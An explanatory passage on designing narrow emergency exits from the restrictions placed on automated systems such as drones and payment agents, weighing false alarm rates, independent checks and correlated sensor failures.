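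The main difficulty is false triggers. Burian and colleagues cite 200 false smoke alarms for every real one in US aircraft cargo compartments between 1994 and 1999. A rule that allowed a departure at every such alarm would nearly always allow it needlessly. Suppose a drone motor fails on one flight in 100,000 and the sensor falsely reports a failure on one flight in 1,000. If the drone landed at every report, it would make 100 unnecessary landings for every necessary one. A second check that wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100 would reduce this to one unnecessary landing per necessary one, if the two checks fail independently and neither misses a real failure.

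It is hard to guarantee that sensors and checks will fail independently. Cold air froze two of the Lufthansa A321's three sensors in the same way, and a damaged wire could feed bad data to both of the drone's checks. Designers can reduce this risk by using checks that work on different principles, such as comparing the motor's electrical current with how the aircraft is moving.

Attackers can try to exploit any exit from the restrictions, so a system that can safely wait for a person, such as a payment agent, may be better off without one. Where waiting is dangerous, the exit can still be limited to what the emergency requires, as the pilot's authority is. The drone could then land on the field but could not fly on to the operator's depot for a cheaper repair.
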